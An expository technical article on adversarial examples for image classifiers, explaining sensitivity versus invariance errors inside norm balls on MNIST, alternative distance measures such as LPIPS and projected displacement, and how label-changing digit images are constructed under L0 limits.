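# Label-changing images inside standard norm balls, and the tradeoff between sensitivity and invariance in robust classifiers

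## Two kinds of error around a correctly classified image

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a trained neural network will often switch to a wrong label after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Most defences try to make the model keep its prediction for every image within a fixed distance, the radius, of a given image. The region inside that radius is a norm ball.

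Requiring a classifier to give the same answer throughout a norm ball makes sense only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that the label often changes within the ball on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at radii then in common use. Humans see a different digit in some of the ball's images, and a model that keeps its original prediction on them is wrong. A model can therefore fail near a correctly classified image by being too sensitive, and changing its answer when the digit is the same, or by being too invariant, and keeping its answer when the digit has changed. Most of the research was on excess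 sensitivity.

### MNIST and three ways to measure a change

LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, in *The MNIST Database*. The source images were pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and then placed its centre of mass at the centre of the image. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (ink). Robustness researchers usually rescale these values to between 0 and 1, and a histogram by Jacobsen and colleagues shows that they cluster near the two ends of that range.

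A radius requires a measure of distance, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three that the field uses most. L0 counts the pixels that differ between two images. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. L∞ is the largest change at any single pixel, so an L∞ limit allows every pixel to change by up to the same amount at once.

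A picture of nine pixels is enough to show how far the three can disagree. Take a vertical stroke:

```
0  1  0
0  1  0
0  1  0
```

| Change to the stroke | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all nine pixels 0.3 towards grey | 9 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Turn one corner pixel from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raise both top corners from 0 to 0.45 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Washing out the whole picture and blackening one corner are changes of nearly the same size in L2. Washing out the picture is the larger change in L0, by nine times, but it is less than a third as large in L∞. It leaves the stroke perfectly readable, while the change in the last row adds a faint bar across the top that makes the stroke look something like a T.

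A radius means little without its norm. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 0.3 × 28, or 8.4. A model trained to withstand L2 changes of length 2 has not been trained against changes that large. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around any purely black and white image contains a uniform grey square, since every pixel can move to the midpoint. Carlini and Wagner accept that none of the three norms perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and they leave the search for a better measure to others.

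### The oracle, and what robust error counts

Claiming that an altered image has changed class requires a source of true labels for images that no dataset contains. Tramèr and colleagues call this source the oracle, a function O that maps any image to its true label, or to a "garbage class" ⊥ if it has none. For digits, the oracle is in practice a group of people who look at the picture and name the digit, if they see one. They would assign the uniform grey square to ⊥. The oracle is assumed to agree with the given labels on the dataset, but it also labels many images that would never appear in a cleaned and centred collection like MNIST, because people can agree on how to read them.

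In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input that someone has designed to make the model f give a wrong output, that is, an altered image x′ with f(x′) ≠ O(x′). This is hard to use, since somebody has to look at every candidate. Researchers adopted a substitute that a computer can check alone. Let x be a test image with label y that the model classifies correctly. In the definition of Tramèr and colleagues, a sensitivity adversarial example with bound ε is an image x′ such that

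- f(x′) ≠ f(x), and
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for the chosen norm.

The oracle no longer appears in either condition. It matters only through their shared assumption that no change of size ε or less alters the true label.

Robust error at radius ε is the share of test images for which at least one image in the ball receives a label other than y:

robust error(ε) = probability over (x, y) that some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y

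Robust accuracy is one minus robust error. The label y is always that of the original image, so if the ball around a 3 contains an image that everybody reads as a 5, and the model labels it 5, this counts as a robust error.

Adversarial training is meant to make this error small. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change within the ball that raises the model's loss the most, and the outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to reduce that worst-case loss. For the inner problem they use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step leaves the ball, moves back to the nearest point inside it. The model then trains on the perturbed image in place of the original, with the original's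 label. Because the perturbed image depends on the weights, it is not obvious that this should reduce the worst-case loss. Madry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which states that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the worst point gives a descent direction for the whole nested problem. In their experiments the worst-case loss fell consistently.

A model that survives PGD might still fall to a better attack. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image. An attack can only put an upper limit on a model's robustness, whereas certification proves that no image in the ball changes the prediction. Zhang and colleagues (2019), for instance, trained an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, the model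 provably outputs the original label on every image whose pixels all lie within 0.4 of the original's. The proof covers only the model's output, and no calculation on the network's weights can determine whether people would still read those images as the same digit.

### The invariance error

For the opposite failure Tramèr and colleagues bring the oracle back. Starting again from a correctly classified image x, an invariance adversarial example with bound ε is an image x′ such that

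- f(x′) = f(x),
- O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥, and
- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In their first illustration, changing only 20 pixels turns an MNIST 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model labels both images 3. Excluding ⊥, the label for images that show no digit, keeps smudges and grey squares from being counted as errors. A digit classifier must output some digit, so it has no right answer for such images.

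If the assumption behind the sensitivity definition holds at radius ε, invariance examples occur only at larger radii. If it fails, the ball around an image of a 3 may contain an image that has become a 5. A model that still classifies the changed image as a 3 makes an invariance error, but a model that correctly classifies it as a 5 makes a sensitivity error under the definition. Whether this happens around a given image depends on how small a change can alter its true class.

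One fix is to define sensitivity error so that the true label must stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues did this in 2019 by requiring a "perturbation-based" adversarial example to satisfy O(x′) = O(x). *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) has the same requirement, so a change that alters the true label cannot count as adversarial. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) separates "consistent" attacks, which preserve the true label, from those that change it, and notes that standard robust error counts both, so it is only an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to label-preserving changes. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the true label depends on the input only along a single direction, so any change perpendicular to that direction preserves the label.

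These definitions are more precise, but the last two get their precision from mathematical settings in which a formula gives the true label. Nobody has such a formula for handwriting, so checking the condition on digits means asking people. The looser definition is probably still worth keeping for that reason, and because defenders train against it and report results under it.

The invariance definition needs a size limit because it would be trivial without one. Suppose a model classifies some 8 correctly. Any other digit in the test set that the model mistakes for an 8 would then count, unaltered, as an invariance example for that image, because the prediction is the same and the true label is different. A model with 99% accuracy misclassifies about 100 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and each of those would count as an invariance example for every correctly classified image of the class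 the model confuses it with. The definition would then measure only ordinary test error. With the limit, it picks out mistakes in the region where the defence is meant to ensure correct behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge introduced invariance attacks in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), which appeared at ICLR in 2019. They set no limit on the size of the change to the image, but required the model's internal features or its logits (the raw class scores before the final decision) to stay the same, which is far stricter than requiring the same predicted label. To find such images, they used bijective networks, which discard no information about the input and can therefore run backwards. In March 2019, Jacobsen and Behrmann, now with Carlini, Tramèr and Papernot, restricted the attack to norm balls in the paper they presented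 at an ICLR workshop on safe machine learning. The same five authors published a fuller version at ICML in 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which it was hard to find images of different true classes to which a robust model gave nearly the same logits. By that measure, robust models look less invariant than ordinary ones. But a model can give two images the same label even when their logits differ, so results about internal features do not carry over to final labels inside a norm ball, or vice versa.

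### Two extreme models

Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that gives every image the same label. No change to an image alters its prediction, so it has no sensitivity adversarial examples, and its robust accuracy equals its plain accuracy at every radius. But if someone turns a correctly classified digit into a different digit, the classifier keeps the old label, which is now wrong. They conclude that the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness needs a third term, and that one should track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together.

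The constant classifier is easy to detect because it would be right only about one time in ten on MNIST. A second toy model from the same paper is more troubling because it does well on the ordinary test set. It sets each pixel to 0 or 1 by thresholding at 0.5, then feeds the result to a normal neural network. This barely reduces accuracy, since most MNIST pixels are already near 0 or 1. It also makes the model much more robust to L∞ perturbations, because a background pixel at 0 must rise by 0.5, or an ink pixel at 1 must fall by 0.5, before the threshold flips it. Most smaller changes therefore never reach the network. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes flip more easily.

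Thresholding also erases changes that matter to a reader. In the nine-pixel picture, the faint bar at 0.45 turns the stroke into a T, but thresholding removes the bar. Jacobsen and colleagues show the same effect with pairs of real digits, such as a one and a four, that a person reads differently but that become identical after thresholding. The network therefore has to give both the same label, and it does so confidently. These are a few constructed examples without a success rate, so they show only that the failure is possible.

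Still, real defences somewhat resemble this toy example. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites experimental evidence that networks trained adversarially on MNIST learn thresholding filters without having them built in, and reports that networks with explicit thresholding filters reached good L∞ robustness from significantly fewer training samples. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) criticizes a leading defence for doing little better than plain binarization of the input and for classifying unrecognizable images with high certainty. If trained defences get much of their robustness from something like a threshold, they are likely to share its blind spot to some degree.

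### Why the experiments use MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples because its pixels are almost binary and its classes are well separated, which is unusual for vision tasks. They chose it because an invariance error inside a ball requires a model whose prediction stays the same across that ball, and MNIST was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained models that were strongly robust at large radii. On harder datasets, models at the time still changed their predictions after very small perturbations, so there was little excess invariance of this kind to find.

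Both papers also dispute the view that robust classification on MNIST was close to solved, which had led many researchers to move on to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of natural images. (Both cite Schott and colleagues for this view, although Schott and colleagues had written that MNIST was far from solved before presenting their own model.) MNIST favours the defences, as Jacobsen and colleagues argue, because if keeping predictions constant in a norm ball is going to work on any vision task, it should work on this one. A failure on MNIST therefore counts against the method more than a failure on a harder dataset would, but it does not show how large the problem is elsewhere. Tramèr and colleagues predicted in 2020 that other vision tasks would show the same tradeoff once somebody could train strongly robust models for them, but photographs lack the near-binary pixels that make a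 threshold so effective on MNIST.

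## When no model can avoid both errors at one radius

A robustness test at radius ε is fair to a test image only if no image of another class lies within ε of it. For an image x with true label y, Tramèr and colleagues therefore define the size of the smallest change that moves it to another class:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥

This label-changing distance depends on the image, the norm and the oracle, but not on any model. Again, changes that only make the digit unrecognizable do not count. The distance need not be the same for every image. Adding a short bar to the top of a 1 can turn it into a 7, and a carelessly written 4 may be a few pixels away from a 9.

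### The dichotomy

Suppose a model f classifies x correctly and the radius ε is at least ε*(x), so the ball around x contains some image x′ of another class. If f(x′) = f(x), then x′ is an invariance adversarial example, and if f(x′) ≠ f(x), it is a sensitivity adversarial example under the 2020 definition.

Every model that classifies x correctly therefore makes at least one of the two errors inside the ball. The argument does not depend on the model's architecture or training, so more data or a larger network cannot prevent this.

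The dichotomy is also suspiciously easy, because it covers even a model that agrees with the oracle on every possible image. Under the 2019 definition, which requires an unchanged true label, such a model makes neither error at any radius. The conflict therefore comes from the objective of keeping one label throughout a ball of fixed radius. Once the radius reaches ε*(x), a model can meet that objective at x only by misclassifying x′. The dichotomy does not show that a classifier must choose between ignoring irrelevant changes and noticing relevant ones.

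An example with points in a plane shows this. A point's true label is "positive" when its first coordinate is above zero and "negative" otherwise, so the second coordinate has no effect on the label. For x = (0.2, 0), the nearest negative point in L2 distance is (0, 0), so ε*(x) = 0.2.

At radius 0.1, the first coordinate is always at least 0.1, so every point in the ball is positive. A model can therefore make the same prediction throughout the ball and always be correct. At radius 0.5, the ball also contains negative points, such as (−0.2, 0), which is 0.4 from x. The table compares three models at this larger radius. All three classify x correctly and keep their prediction throughout the smaller ball.

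| Model answers "positive" when | Sensitivity example (2020 definition) | Sensitivity example with true label unchanged | Invariance example |
|---|---|---|---|
| first coordinate > 0 (the true rule) | (−0.2, 0) | none | none |
| first coordinate > second coordinate | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.2, −0.25) |
| first coordinate > −0.4 | none | none | (−0.2, 0) |

The model with the threshold at −0.4 has lower robust error around x than the true rule, but it mislabels every point whose first coordinate lies between −0.4 and 0.

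The model that compares the two coordinates makes both errors and shows why a small radius is not a complete remedy. It passes the test at radius 0.1, but moving x to (0.2, 0.3) makes it misclassify, even though only the irrelevant coordinate changes. In the tradeoff Tramèr and colleagues describe, a radius below ε*(x) can leave a model too sensitive to larger changes that preserve the label, and a radius above it forces the model to be too invariant.

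### What to compare the prediction with

Theoretical papers usually call robust error "adversarial risk", and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no agreed definition of it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the variety to a single choice. An attacker turns x into x′, and the model gives some answer on x′. One can compare that answer with

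- the model's own answer on x ("prediction change"),
- the true label of x ("corrupted instance"), or
- the true label of x′ ("error region").

The 2020 definition of a sensitivity example compares the model's answer on x′ with its answer on x, while robust error compares it with the true label of x. These two labels are the same when the model classifies x correctly. Only a comparison with the true label of x′ guarantees that the model is wrong on x′, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend this comparison. It counts both invariance examples and sensitivity examples that keep the true label as errors, and a perfect classifier has no errors under it. If the model classifies the original images correctly, all three comparisons agree under a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity", where no nearby change alters the true label (ε < ε*(x) for every x, in the notation above).

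Counting only real mistakes does not make robustness easy, however. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of n bits. They prove that, for any true labelling and any classifier that errs on 1% of the strings, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can reach a misclassified string from half of all inputs when n is large. For strings of 10,000 bits that is about 117 flips, and about twice as many suffice for 99% of inputs. Only a classifier with no errors is immune, because it has no misclassified strings to reach. They note that the result does not cover the distributions that produce images, so it gives no figure for MNIST. It does suggest that some of the difficulty would remain under a better definition of robustness.

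Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, go further and call the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness an illusion created by the definition. They measure robustness relative to a base classifier g, which for images is human vision. A change counts as adversarial only if it is within the radius, g gives the same label before and after it, and the model agrees with g before it but not after. They then study the objective

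ordinary error + λ × adversarial error

where λ sets how much weight robustness gets. If g is the most accurate rule possible, they prove that every model minimizing this sum is also as accurate as possible, whatever the value of λ. The reason is simple. A model that agrees with g everywhere has the lowest possible ordinary error, and its adversarial error is zero because it changes its answer only where g does. So no amount of weight on robustness costs any accuracy.

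The theorem assumes that the model can be any measurable function and that the data distribution is known exactly. It does not show that training on a finite sample would find such a model. If g is not the most accurate rule, the tradeoff returns because the two terms favor different models.

Suggala and colleagues also give a margin condition under which the minimizers of the usual objective, which ignores whether the label has changed, are again as accurate as possible. The condition is that the probability of drawing an x with a differently labelled point within ε is zero. When every input has a class, this means that ε*(x) > ε for almost every x. If the condition fails, the minimizers may be less accurate.

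Suggala and colleagues seem right that a model without either error exists in principle, but, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the commonly used objective does not reward such a model once the radius is too large. How much this matters in practice depends on how many images have a label-changing distance below the radius in use.

### A lower bound on the number of exposed images

Let p be the share of test images with ε*(x) ≤ ε, and let R be a model's robust accuracy at the same ε. On a share R of the images the model outputs the original label everywhere in the ball. Two groups that make up shares R and p of the same test set must have at least R + p − 1 in common, since together they cannot cover more than the whole set. For every image that is in both groups, the model classifies the original correctly (the unaltered image is itself in the ball) and gives the same label to an image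 of another class. Hence

share of images open to an invariance error ≥ R + p − 1

If a model has 90% robust accuracy at a given radius and 30% of the images have a label-changing image within that radius, then at least 20% of the images are vulnerable to an invariance error.

The bound also implies that a model with no invariance errors has R ≤ 1 − p, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 70% when p is 30%. This applies even to the perfect classifier, which a leaderboard at that radius would rank below the 90% model. A defence can score above 70% only by mislabelling some altered images.

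Both inputs are hard to measure, but the errors have different consequences. Robust accuracy under attack may overstate R, and the bound with it. Certified accuracy cannot, which makes certified models the cleanest place to apply the bound. The share p is more likely to come out too low. If people agree that an altered image shows a new digit, then a label-changing image is in range, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that there is none. A value of p that is too low weakens the bound without invalidating it. (A value from a few dozen images also has ordinary sampling error, in either direction.)

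The true share may be much higher than the bound R + p − 1, because the bound leaves out every case where a model fails the robustness test at one point in a ball but still gives the old label to the image that has changed class. When R and p add up to less than one, the bound gives no information.

### Distances that match the labels

If the trouble comes from balls that contain the wrong images, one could look for a distance whose balls contain the right ones. Tramèr and colleagues define what a perfect distance would look like. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x and any two images x₁ and x₂ such that x₁ has the same true label as x and x₂ does not,

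dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Otherwise the distance and the oracle are misaligned. L2 is misaligned in the plane example because (0.2, 5) is 5 away from x and has the same label, while (−0.1, 0) is 0.3 away and has a different label. Every L2 ball around x that contains the first point also contains the second.

Tramèr and colleagues then prove, in Lemma 4, that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance for digits, a classifier can store one labelled image of each digit and give each new image the label of the closest stored one. If the new image is a 3, only the stored 3 shares its class, so alignment guarantees that the stored 3 is strictly closer than the other nine. The label is therefore correct, and the same holds for every digit. (An eleventh stored image, showing no digit, would handle ⊥.) Their proof uses limits of sequences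 of images, but the result follows directly from the definition of an aligned distance.

Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can construct an aligned distance. Let the distance between two images be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Images of the same class are then always closer than images of different classes, so the distance is aligned. But it is useless as a guide to robustness, because a ball of radius one half around any 3 is the set of all 3s, and being robust inside it just means classifying every 3 correctly.

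Tramèr and colleagues conclude that in general one cannot hope for an aligned distance, meaning one that places every image of a class closer to every other image of that class than to anything else. The proof is sound, but alignment is a much stronger property than robust classification needs, because the ball around one 3 does not have to contain all possible 3s.

A small change to the plane example shows that misalignment alone does not force an error at a given radius. Let points with a first coordinate of 1 or more be positive, let points with a first coordinate of −1 or less be negative, and let everything in between belong to no class. L2 is still misaligned, because (1, 0) is 10 away from (1, 10) in its own class and only 2 away from (−1, 0) in the other. Yet at radius 0.9 a model can keep its prediction constant around every labelled point without being wrong. An error becomes unavoidable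 when the radius reaches ε*(x), and one could prevent that by choosing a smaller radius, or a different radius for each image.

The lemma also covers only perfect distances, and a good approximation might be enough. Digit classifiers with 99% accuracy are easy to train, and the construction above turns one into a distance that is right for at least 98% of randomly drawn pairs, since it can fail only if the classifier is wrong about one of the two images. But an attacker will search for the pairs on which the classifier is wrong instead of drawing pairs at random.

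### A learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the norm with a distance that a neural network computes. They use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which earlier researchers had developed to measure how similar two images look. Both images pass through an image classifier, and the calculation uses the activations inside the network rather than its final answer. At each position in each layer, it scales the activations across channels to length one. It then divides each layer by the square root of its width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

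d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

To test whether this matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of images, each made up of a photograph and an adversarially altered version of it. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and the worker then said whether the two were the same or different. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. It also included identical pairs as a check, and workers called these different only 4.1% of the time. When LPIPS was computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance of an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of its pairs that workers called different. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS distance matched the workers' answers better than L2 distance did.

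This correlation is good evidence about visibility, which matters for Laidlaw and colleagues because they target changes that people cannot see, rather than the wider set of all images on which a model and people disagree. But an obvious change can leave the label the same, like a sticker on a photograph of a dog. Workers never had to name what was in the picture, so the correlation does not show whether LPIPS puts label-changing images farther away than label-preserving ones. The correlation is also between averages over whole attacks, so it can be high even when LPIPS predicts visibility poorly for individual images.

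A small enough LPIPS radius probably avoids the dichotomy, since a change that nobody can see should not alter what people call the image. But large, harmless changes then fall outside the ball, as they do with a small L2 radius. LPIPS also resembles the construction in Lemma 4, with an imperfect classifier in place of the perfect one. If its network has nearly the same activations for two images of different classes, the LPIPS distance between them is small, and a model trained to be robust under LPIPS may learn to confuse them.

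### A threat that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues take a different approach in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. A norm assigns the same size to a change whatever its direction and whatever image it starts from. Their measure, projected displacement, depends on both. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and they write g(x, u) for the distance one can go before that happens. The threat of a change δ is

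threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u. The threat is therefore the largest fraction of the distance to another class that δ covers along any unsafe direction.

In the original plane example, with x = (0.2, 0), compare three changes that all have length 0.4.

| Change | Threat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to (−0.2, 0) | 2 | It moves 0.4 towards a boundary that is 0.2 away |
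| Up, to (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | It moves 0.28 along the diagonal up and to the left, where the boundary is 0.28 away |
| Right, to (0.6, 0) | 0 | It moves along no unsafe direction |

L2 and L∞ assign these changes the same size. Projected displacement assigns the highest threat to the change that alters the label. It somewhat overstates the threat of upward changes, which never alter the label but have a threat above 1 when they are longer than 0.4. That limit is still twice the upward movement that any safe L2 ball allows.

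Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change that alters the true label has a threat above 1. The true labelling is therefore perfectly robust at threshold 1, and a model that matches it avoids both errors. They also prove that any model that is not robust at this threshold must misclassify some input, so training for robustness does not conflict with correctness. As with Lemma 4, however, calculating the threat requires the true classes.

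For real images, the method takes the unsafe directions at x to be those towards stored training images of other classes, 50 per class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, that makes 49,950 directions. The label must change somewhere between x and each stored image, but the exact point is unknown, so the method assumes it is halfway. The theorem does not apply to this version, which will miss a label change that comes before the halfway point or in a direction that no stored image represents.

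The test compared two groups of changes to ImageNet photographs. The safe changes were noise, blur, compression, fog and other common corruptions, in 150 combinations of type and severity, each applied to 5,000 images. The unsafe changes replaced a photograph entirely with one from a different class. Many of the corruptions were as large in L∞ as a complete replacement, so no L∞ radius could include the safe changes and exclude the unsafe ones. Projected displacement had thresholds that excluded the replacements and included most of the corruptions. So did DreamSim, a perceptual distance tuned on human judgements of similarity.

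This is an easy test for a measure of label change, because replacing the whole photograph is about the largest label-changing perturbation possible. The test did not include the hard cases, which are small edits near ε*(x). One illustration also suggests that the measure can overrate changes to the background and underrate changes to the object. A corruption of the background alone scored 1.4, above the threshold, while a corruption of the object alone scored 0.68. Restricting the calculation to the object's pixels changed these scores to 0 and 1.78, but this requires a program that can find the object.

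Muthukumar and colleagues also re-evaluated six robust ImageNet models at an L∞ radius of 16/255 after adding a limit on the attacks' projected displacement. Robust accuracy rose for all six, from 25% to 32% for the best model and from 4% to 17% for the worst. They take this as a sign that the added limit removes unsafe changes, but it might equally reflect a weaker attack. They ran a standard L∞ attack and then shrank its output to fit the added limit, and they acknowledge that an attack designed for that limit would often give lower robust accuracy.

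Projected displacement needs no pretrained network, and its permitted regions are convex, so an attack like PGD can easily move back inside after each step. The corresponding step for LPIPS is only approximate. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that perceptual distances based on neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Neither method has been shown to separate label-preserving from label-changing edits when the edits are small.

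### Two spheres

An imperfect model can make both errors even when the definitions are strict. Jacobsen and colleagues observe that a linear map's sensitivity depends on the direction it stretches most, while its invariance depends on the directions it shrinks most or ignores. The two are generally unrelated, so fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other.

Jacobsen and colleagues' worked example uses a synthetic task introduced by Gilmer and colleagues. Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which one. A perfect classifier computes the point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15. Jacobsen and colleagues study a model that computes this distance using only the first 490 coordinates and compares it with a threshold b, which they place midway between the two classes in the training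 data.

Ignoring ten coordinates barely changes the length the model computes for a random point. On average, the other 490 coordinates hold 98% of the point's squared length, so the computed length is about 0.99 on the inner sphere and 1.29 on the outer one. The threshold falls between these values, so the model is nearly 100% accurate on test data. An attacker can exploit the ten ignored coordinates in two ways.

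- **Sensitivity:** Start from a point on the outer sphere. Shrink the visible coordinates until their length is just below b, and enlarge the hidden ones so that the total length stays at 1.3. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the model now places it on the inner one. For a typical point this takes a change of a little under 0.5 in L2.
- **Invariance:** Start from a point on the inner sphere. Leave the visible coordinates alone and enlarge the hidden ones until the total length is 1.3. The point has moved to the outer sphere, but the model's answer cannot change, because nothing that it measures has changed. For a typical point this takes a change of about 0.7.

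Each attack works from only one sphere. A point on the inner sphere has a visible length of at most 1, which is below b, so moving it along that sphere cannot make the model classify it as outer. A correctly classified point on the outer sphere has a visible length above b, and therefore above 1, so it cannot reach the inner sphere without changing its visible coordinates.

Here the sensitivity attack leaves the true label unchanged, so the errors it finds are real. A search within a norm ball could also have included points where the label should change. The spheres are only 0.3 apart, so a ball of radius 0.5 around an outer point contains inner points, which even a perfect classifier would label differently. The attacks avoid this by staying on the spheres, where a point's distance from the center gives its true label.

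Both attacks end at points on the outer sphere whose visible length is too short. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a full account of the model's failures requires both attacks, which is clearly right for a tester who starts from only one sphere. But a search for any point where the model disagrees with the true label, as in the error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues, would find these points from either sphere.

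## Making digits that change class under L0 and L∞ limits

Unlike the two spheres, handwritten digits have no formula for the true label, but MNIST has about 6,000 labelled training examples of each digit. To turn an 8 into another digit, one can search these examples for a 3 or a 9 that closely resembles the 8 and copy the parts that differ into the 8. Jacobsen and colleagues built their attack on this idea, and Tramèr and colleagues later stated it more generally.

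### Finding the nearest image of another class

The general procedure takes a source image x with label y and has three steps.

1. Collect all training images with a label other than y.
2. Apply to each of them many transformations that should not change its label, such as small rotations and shifts.
3. Return whichever transformed image is closest to x under the chosen norm.

Jacobsen and colleagues allow rotations of up to 20 degrees, horizontal or vertical shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears (which slant the digit sideways) of up to 20%, and resizing by up to 50%.

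Without the transformations, closeness would depend mostly on where each writer put the strokes. For example, two identical vertical strokes, each two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, differ in 40 pixels if one is a pixel to the right of the other. Shifting one stroke by a pixel removes the difference. Pixels that still differ after the best alignment are more likely to reflect a real difference between the two digits.

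The procedure relies on the transformed images keeping their labels, though the allowed transformations are fairly large. A 20% shear tilts an upright stroke by about 11 degrees, and adding the largest rotation brings the tilt to about 31 degrees, which still leaves most digits readable. A 6-pixel shift is riskier because a full-size MNIST digit has only about 4 pixels of margin on each side, so its edge can fall outside the frame. Jacobsen and colleagues assume only that small transformations of this kind are less likely to change a digit's label than changes within a norm ball. They checked this with human judges and dropped any candidate that violated the assumption.

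A search for the nearest image also tends to find atypical ones. The 9 in the training set closest to a given 4 is likely to be badly written, and people might read it as a 4. This is probably why the attack succeeded more often when Jacobsen and colleagues first removed the least typical 20% of training images. They do not say how they measured typicality, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to choose a measure.

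The label of the image from step 3 is fairly certain, since the image is a real training digit that has only been moved or reshaped a little. But the image is usually further from x than necessary, and under L∞ it is almost always outside the ball. Both versions of the attack therefore start from x and change it only part of the way towards this image. This makes the change smaller but the new label less certain.

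### Changing as few pixels as possible

Under L0, each changed pixel counts the same, however much it changes. The aim is therefore to copy only the target pixels that x needs to become a different digit. Jacobsen and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. Mark every pixel at which the source and the aligned target differ by more than 0.5.
2. Divide the marked pixels into groups by spectral clustering, a method that links similar points into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest.
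3. Make one candidate image for every possible subset of the groups, by applying the changes in that subset to the source and leaving its other pixels alone.
4. Score the candidates with a generative model of digits, and use the scores to pick one that has changed class.

They call the threshold of 0.5 arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because rotating or resizing a digit slightly changes the brightness of many pixels, and an exact count of differing pixels would include all of them. The search for the nearest image has the same problem, so a reimplementation should probably ignore tiny differences there too.

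Step 3 is best read as giving each marked pixel in the chosen groups the target's value. The published formula instead adds the marked pixels to the source image, with each pixel marked either yes or no. Taken literally, this could only add ink, and a pixel that already had ink would go from 1 to 2. But turning an 8 into a 3, the example Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate, requires removing ink from the left side.

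A very coarse 8 and 3 show how the steps fit together. The 3 has a small tail at the bottom right, and the letters mark three one-pixel groups.

```
source (8)     target (3)     groups
1 1 1 0        1 1 1 0        . . . .
1 0 1 0        0 0 1 0        A . . .
1 1 1 0        1 1 1 0        . . . .
1 0 1 0        0 0 1 0        B . . .
1 1 1 0        1 1 1 1        . . . C
```

Three groups have eight subsets, including the empty one, which returns the source.

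| Groups copied from the target | Changed pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 8 |
| A | 1 | no clear digit |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 8 with a tail |
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | no clear digit |
| B and C | 2 | 9 with a tail |
| A, B and C | 3 | 3 with a tail |

Copying everything gives a 3 but changes a pixel on the tail unnecessarily. Copying only A and B gives a 3 with two changes. The illustration by Jacobsen and colleagues also has three groups, only one of which matters, and one of its candidates is a successful 3 with unnecessary pixels added at the bottom. They do not say how many groups to use in general. The number of candidates doubles with each extra group, so ten groups would give 1,024.

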